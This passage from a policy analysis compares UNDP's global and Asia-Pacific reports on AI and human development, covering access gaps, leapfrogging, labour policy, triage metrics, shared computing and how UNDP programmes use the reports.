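Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make that dependence less worrying. A ministry that has downloaded a capable model can keep using it whatever the developer does next, and adapt it to local languages. But the ministry still needs computers, electricity and engineers, either its own or shared with neighbouring countries. Open-weight models are therefore most useful to countries that are already fairly well prepared.

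China is an important exception to the idea that rich countries lead in AI and poor ones follow. It accounts for nearly 70 percent of global AI patents, according to UNDP. Patents are a crude measure, since firms in some countries file them much more readily than firms in others, and many patented inventions never become products. But few people would deny that China is a leader in AI, even though its price-adjusted income per person in 2023 was about $22,000, less than half the average for very high HDI countries. Its population of 1.4 billion helps explain this, because a country that large can pay for a great deal of research even with a modest average income. Small countries such as Bhutan don't have that option.

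Concentrated supply may also affect the answers AI gives. The global report draws on Atari and others (2025), who compared ChatGPT's answers to the World Values Survey, a long-running study of beliefs and values, with those of people in 65 countries. ChatGPT's answers were closest to those of people in very high HDI countries and furthest from those in low HDI countries.

This is good evidence of cultural bias in one product, but weaker evidence that AI will make countries' incomes diverge. Someone who asks why her maize leaves are turning yellow needs an answer that is right for her soil, and bias in ChatGPT's answers about religion or divorce makes little difference to that. The bias matters more if she asks for marriage advice, or if a school uses ChatGPT to teach civics. It could also discourage people from using AI at all. Conceição's team report that a country's cultural distance from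 the United States helps explain how much people there use ChatGPT.

### Could poorer countries leapfrog?

Schellekens accepts that AI could let countries leapfrog, or skip a stage of development, as many did when they adopted mobile phones without first running a landline to every house.

The strongest argument for leapfrogging is that AI could be most valuable where experts are scarce. A clinic with no radiologist has more to gain from software that reads scans than a hospital with ten. Similarly, the least skilled staff in the call-centre study improved most.

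The bureau has collected some promising examples. In Mongolia, according to Schellekens, AI-driven credit scoring has delivered more than $70 million in small loans to nearly 4,000 businesses. Digital tools in Viet Nam reach about 39 million farmers, and flood-forecasting systems in northeast India have doubled the accuracy of predictions. Bhutan is trying out AI tutors in schools. Most of these figures measure reach or technical performance, not how much better off people became. None of the four countries is in the low HDI group, so the examples are also weak evidence that the poorest countries can leapfrog.

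"A Matter of Choice" points out that AI, "the new electricity", depends on access to conventional electricity. Countries therefore cannot skip electrification the way mobile phones let them skip landlines.

AI reached 1.2 billion users in three years, and nearly 70 percent of them live in developing countries. But about five in six of the world's people live in those countries, so a person there is less than half as likely to use AI as a person in a rich country. The gap is much wider at the extremes, with two in three people using AI tools in some high-income economies and close to 5 percent in many low-income countries. At those rates, each user in the poorer country would have to benefit about 13 times as much as each user in the richer one for the average benefit per person to be equal.

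The gap in access could close quickly, as it did for mobile phones in many places. In his slides, Schellekens cites a reason to doubt that this would be enough to keep inequality from widening. The economists Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri asked in 2018 why incomes had diverged if technology had arrived everywhere. They distinguished how long a technology takes to reach a country from how intensively people there use it. They found that over two centuries, the delays in poor countries had shrunk relative to those in rich ones, but the gap in intensity of use had grown.

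If AI follows this pattern, counting users will make the world look more equal than it is, because a student who asks a chatbot one question a month counts the same as an engineer who works with AI all day. Conceição's team add that countries will differ in whether they use AI to complement people or to compete with them, so even heavy use would not guarantee that a country does well.

The global team's survey suggests that the poorest countries may fall behind while those in the middle keep up. Average use of AI for education, health and work was higher in high HDI countries than in very high ones, but only 14.4 percent in low and medium HDI countries. The survey is nearly two years old and covers only 21 countries, so this is only weak evidence. But AI could plausibly help China and Viet Nam catch up with rich countries while Afghanistan and South Sudan fall further behind. Inequality would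 then look smaller if every person is given equal weight than if every country is, because far more people live in China and Viet Nam.

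## From global recommendations to plans for Asia and the Pacific

Viet Nam and Afghanistan need different things from AI, but "A Matter of Choice" recommends the same three areas of action for both. "The Next Great Divergence" groups countries by what their governments can manage and gives each group its own list of actions. These plans are easier to follow, but they include much less about jobs.

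### The global report's three areas of action

The first area is the complementarity economy, which UNDP suggests encouraging by rebalancing taxes on capital and labour. Suppose answering a customer's query costs a company $1.80 in wages and 20 cents in payroll tax, while a chatbot can do it for $1.90. The company saves money by switching, but only because of the tax. If the government taxed capital income instead to raise the same revenue, the staff would be cheaper than the chatbot. But the company would still switch to a chatbot that costs 20 cents, so the reform mainly discourages so-so AI.

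"A Matter of Choice" recommends a broad tax on capital income rather than a "robot tax", which might hold back innovation. It also recommends subsidies for firms that adopt AI to help their workers. These measures suit countries where most people have formal jobs. In India, where most jobs are informal, a cut in payroll tax would reach few employers.

The team also want more social dialogue, meaning negotiation between employers, workers and governments. In a signed box, Uma Rani and Morgan Williams of the International Labour Organization describe car factories where software sets the pace and traces mistakes to individual workers. The pressure can cause the errors the software is meant to prevent. Rani and Williams want workers to negotiate how firms use these systems. Conceição's team also suggest letting employees opt in to monitoring, but an employee who expects to lose her job if she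 refuses has little choice. She would be safer if a union negotiated the rules for everyone.

The second area is "driving innovation with intent", or steering research towards AI that is good for people as well as profitable. Developers usually test AI on how well it performs tasks. UNDP wants new benchmarks for how much AI contributes to people's wellbeing, opportunity and agency, but leaves the design to researchers. A benchmark for AI tutors, for example, could measure how well pupils do in an exam a month later, without the tutor's help. This would be more informative than testing the tutor's ability to do algebra, but it would be slow, and the developer might have replaced the model before the results came in.

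The third area is "investing in capabilities that count", mainly education and health. Only about 4 percent of children in low HDI countries achieve basic skills in maths and science, compared with 67 percent in very high HDI countries. Conceição's team want schools to teach critical, creative and relational thinking, and to use AI to support teaching methods that already work, such as grouping pupils by what they know instead of by age. Some of the best evidence they cite is for tutoring by phone call, a much older technology, which randomised trials in India, Kenya, Nepal, the Philippines and Uganda found can work at scale.

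### The regional scheme

Schellekens starts with seven principles:

1. judging AI by what it does for human development
2. designing for fairness from the start
3. giving people a collective voice in how AI is governed
4. matching the rules to the size of the risk
5. being open about AI systems and answerable for them
6. building systems that last and can withstand shocks
7. keeping markets competitive and technology open

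Few governments would object to any of these, so the principles alone don't help much in deciding what to do first. The three levels of country capacity are more useful. Lower-capacity countries should concentrate on basic access and affordability, which means power, internet, devices, digital identification and AI that works offline. Transitional countries should expand successful pilots and avoid becoming dependent on one supplier. Higher-capacity countries should strengthen safeguards, promote competition and share models and expertise with their neighbours.

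A large country may fit more than one level. India had the highest self-reported rate of AI skills in the global report's comparison, but it also has villages where an offline tool would be more useful than another data centre. India's state governments might find the scheme more useful than its national government would.

Schellekens also divides the work into three periods. Countries look for quick wins and build foundations in the first 12 months, expand capacity in years one to two, and refine their policies in years three to five. Finally, he lists opportunities, safeguards and things to track in eight sectors, from health to security and justice. In education, the safeguards are data protection, teacher training and bias control, and governments should track learning outcomes, gaps between groups and dropout rates.

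### What the bureau kept, added and left out

| | Global report | Regional report |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Tax reform, subsidies for AI that helps workers, collective bargaining | Skills and domestic talent |
| Measuring AI | New benchmarks for wellbeing, opportunity and agency | Results to track in each sector |
| Education | Critical, creative and relational thinking | AI literacy, computer science and data science |
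| Health | Support for scarce staff, openness with patients, checks for bias | Offline triage, human judgement, ways to appeal |
| Infrastructure | Electricity, internet, shared computing, open models | The same, plus devices and pooling between countries |
| Public purchasing | A way to reward AI that advances human development | A way to prevent corruption and dependence on one supplier |
| Timetable | None | Three periods over five years |

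Both teams put people before technology and treat skills as essential. Conceição's team recommended electricity, shared computing and public purchasing before the bureau did. The bureau added detail about who should do what and when, and Schellekens proposes that countries share computing and data. His examples are a cloud for AI research run by the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) and a South Asian project to build language models for local languages.

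Employment is the largest omission from Schellekens's slides and article, which contain no counterpart to the global report's tax reforms, subsidies or collective bargaining. His principle of "collective voice" comes closest, but it concerns governance in general. Employment is not one of his eight sectors, even though he warns that AI threatens call centres and that Viet Nam and the Philippines may lack the money to cushion job losses. The Philippine government could therefore complete every item in his sector tables and still have no plan for call-centre staff who lose their jobs.

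Others at the launch did raise the problem. According to UNDP, Urvashi Aneja called for better labour market information, new strategies for creating jobs and wider social protection. The global report would be a better starting point for a labour minister, although its tax proposals would need major changes to suit an informal economy.

The results that Schellekens wants governments to track are a partial counterpart to the benchmarks for human development. But a benchmark could influence developers before they release a model, while these results describe a project in one country. The bureau's approach is more realistic for small countries because they have little influence over foreign developers.

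### A rural clinic

In a hypothetical low-capacity country, each rural clinic has one nurse, the power often fails, and the nearest doctor is three hours away. The health ministry wants software for triage, which means deciding which patients need care most urgently.

Conceição's team set no timetable, but their advice suggests how the ministry should spend its first year. It would choose a tool that adds to the nurses' expertise, train them to use it, and tell patients how it affects decisions about their care. UNDP recommends small language models for places with unreliable internet, because they can run on the device itself. The ministry would keep checking for bias, since the side effects of AI in healthcare can change over time. It also shouldn't count on needing fewer nurses, because UNDP thinks personalising healthcare with AI could increase demand for health workers. The ministry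 would have to find its own ways to judge whether patients' wellbeing and agency had improved.

Schellekens gives the ministry a more specific list of steps. In the first year, the ministry would bring power, connections and devices to the clinics, introduce offline triage, and start basic AI training. It would also update its purchasing rules, keep a person involved in decisions, and give patients a simple way to complain. It would test a dashboard showing who was missing out, and track accuracy, access, waiting times, gaps between groups, and trust.

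Accuracy is a risky measure for a triage tool. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 patients are seriously ill. A tool that never refers anyone to hospital is 95 percent accurate, because it is right about the other 950, but it misses all 50 who need help. A second tool finds 45 of the 50 but also refers 190 people who aren't seriously ill. It is only 80.5 percent accurate, yet most nurses would much prefer it. The ministry should therefore count missed cases and unnecessary referrals separately. It should also check that the hospital can treat the 235 people the second tool would refer per 1,000 patients.

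Schellekens asks governments to track learning outcomes in schools and yields and incomes on farms, but in clinics he asks them to track access and waiting times, not recoveries or deaths. Better access and shorter waits usually help patients, but a clinic can see patients quickly and still give them the wrong advice. A health ministry would do best to follow his list and also record recoveries and deaths, which are closer to the wellbeing that Conceição's team want to measure.

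### Better lives or faster service?

The bureau's success stories have a similar weakness. The nearly 600,000 reports that Schellekens cites for Bangkok's Traffy Fondue suggest that people there think it is worth complaining to the city. But handling a report about a broken streetlight can mean just sending it to the right office, without fixing the light. The number of repairs and how long they took would be better evidence.

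Moments of Life, a digital service in Singapore, saves new parents about 105 minutes of paperwork, a real but small improvement in their lives. Singapore is one of the world's richest countries, so its experience provides little evidence of what a weaker administration could achieve.

Loans made using Mongolia's AI-driven credit scoring average roughly $17,500 per business. A loan can change a shopkeeper's life, but she has to repay it. Finding out whether the lending helped would require comparing borrowers' profits with those of similar businesses that didn't get a loan.

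The flood forecasts in northeast India have the clearest way of improving people's lives, because a family with a few more hours' warning can move its animals to higher ground. Schellekens's measure for climate projects, "losses avoided", is the right one here, but he gives figures only for the forecasts themselves.

### One Laptop per Child

Both teams warn against repeating One Laptop per Child, which supplied cheap laptops to schoolchildren in poor countries. Schellekens writes that many of the laptops were unused or misused because schools lacked trained teachers, good local content and reliable connections. UNDP adds that institutions with few resources are more likely to adopt questionable AI. This is worrying because the schools and clinics that most need help may also be the least able to tell a good product from a bad one.

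Schellekens concludes that human capital "must be the priority", but his list for low-capacity countries begins with connectivity, power and devices. At the Bangkok launch, Muthukrishna similarly called for "people first" but also advised, "Build out the basic infrastructure and then think about these soft elements". Ministries can't always do both at once. A government that spends its first year buying tablets and its second training nurses may repeat the mistake. It would be safer to equip a few clinics, train their nurses at the same time, and buy more tablets only if patients there did better.

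### Who pays, who governs and who does the work

"The Next Great Divergence" advises low-capacity countries to find "sustainable financing" but doesn't say where. "A Matter of Choice" is more specific. It notes that many developing countries struggle to raise tax revenue above 15 percent of GDP, and suggests that tax authorities use AI to detect fraud and evasion. The extra revenue could pay for schools and digital infrastructure. But a tax office needs good records and skilled staff before AI can help it much, so the poorest countries would probably still need aid at first.

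Sharing computing centres would let small countries use computers they could not afford alone, and would give them more bargaining power with suppliers. But the members would have to agree on who controls the centre, whose work runs first, where to store patients' records, and what happens when a government stops paying. If Bhutan relied on a centre in India, it would still depend on a foreign supplier, although a seat on the board would give it some say in how the centre is run. UNDP warns that richer partners' interests can overshadow local priorities, which is a good reason to settle the voting rules before anyone builds the centre. Neither report proposes such rules.

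The hardest problem is carrying out the plan. LSE's *A new great divergence*, a summary of the regional report, lists weak governance capacity among the risks and presents the phased roadmap as a response, but a government needs that capacity to follow the roadmap. In the first year, Schellekens wants it to expand electricity, internet and devices, set up a task force, test a dashboard, begin training, and update its purchasing guidelines and data laws. Electricity, at least, is hard to expand that quickly. The next period adds investments in computing and local data centres, which a country that still can't power its clinics should probably skip.

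Schellekens makes some allowance for weak administrations. He asks them only for minimum safeguards, simple redress and a "light" dashboard, and suggests they adopt regional standards instead of writing their own. Dividing the work between regulators and national bodies could also help. In Thailand, according to UNDP, regulators in each field lead on guidance for that field while national bodies keep the rules consistent. A small country could copy this for health alone before attempting a national AI strategy.

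### Use in UNDP's own work

UNDP's *Regional programme document for Asia and the Pacific (2026-2029)* (2025) is dated 24 June 2025, seven weeks after the global report came out and more than five months before the regional one. It cites the global report once, for the finding that the region's HDI had risen more than any other region's since 1990. It uses none of the report's arguments about AI, but warns that digital transformation could deepen inequality both between and within countries. It also makes AI one of the programme's priorities, following UNDP's worldwide strategic plan.

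The programme will track how many countries improve on the government AI readiness index produced by the consultancy Oxford Insights. It will also count the public institutions that receive help with digital, data or AI skills. Our imaginary health ministry could add to that count by sending its staff on a course, even if the clinics never got a working tablet. Another indicator, internet use by sex and by urban or rural area, more directly reflects people's lives.

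A governance budget of $18 million over four years covers these AI efforts as well as work on corruption, justice and human rights. Only $3 million comes from UNDP's regular resources, and UNDP lists uncertain funding among the programme's main risks, though it raised 141 percent of its target for the previous programme. Even so, about $4.5 million a year for the whole region can pay for advice and training but not power lines.

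In its November 2025 post, UNDP asked its teams to turn the regional report into new programmes. Events on the report followed in early 2026. In Ulaanbaatar on 12 January, UNDP (2026) and Mongolia's digital ministry presented the report and discussed the country's readiness for AI. *UNDP* (2026), an article in the Philippine newspaper Daily Tribune, gives 18 March as the report's release date, probably because of a later local launch. Diplomat Nepal's *UNDP Launches Regional AI Report, Highlights Nepal's AI Choices* reports that innovators in Kathmandu, including students, pitched six AI projects in fields such as health, justice and agriculture. These events are good evidence that UNDP's country offices promoted the report but weak evidence that governments acted on it, since a ministry can host a launch without changing its budget.
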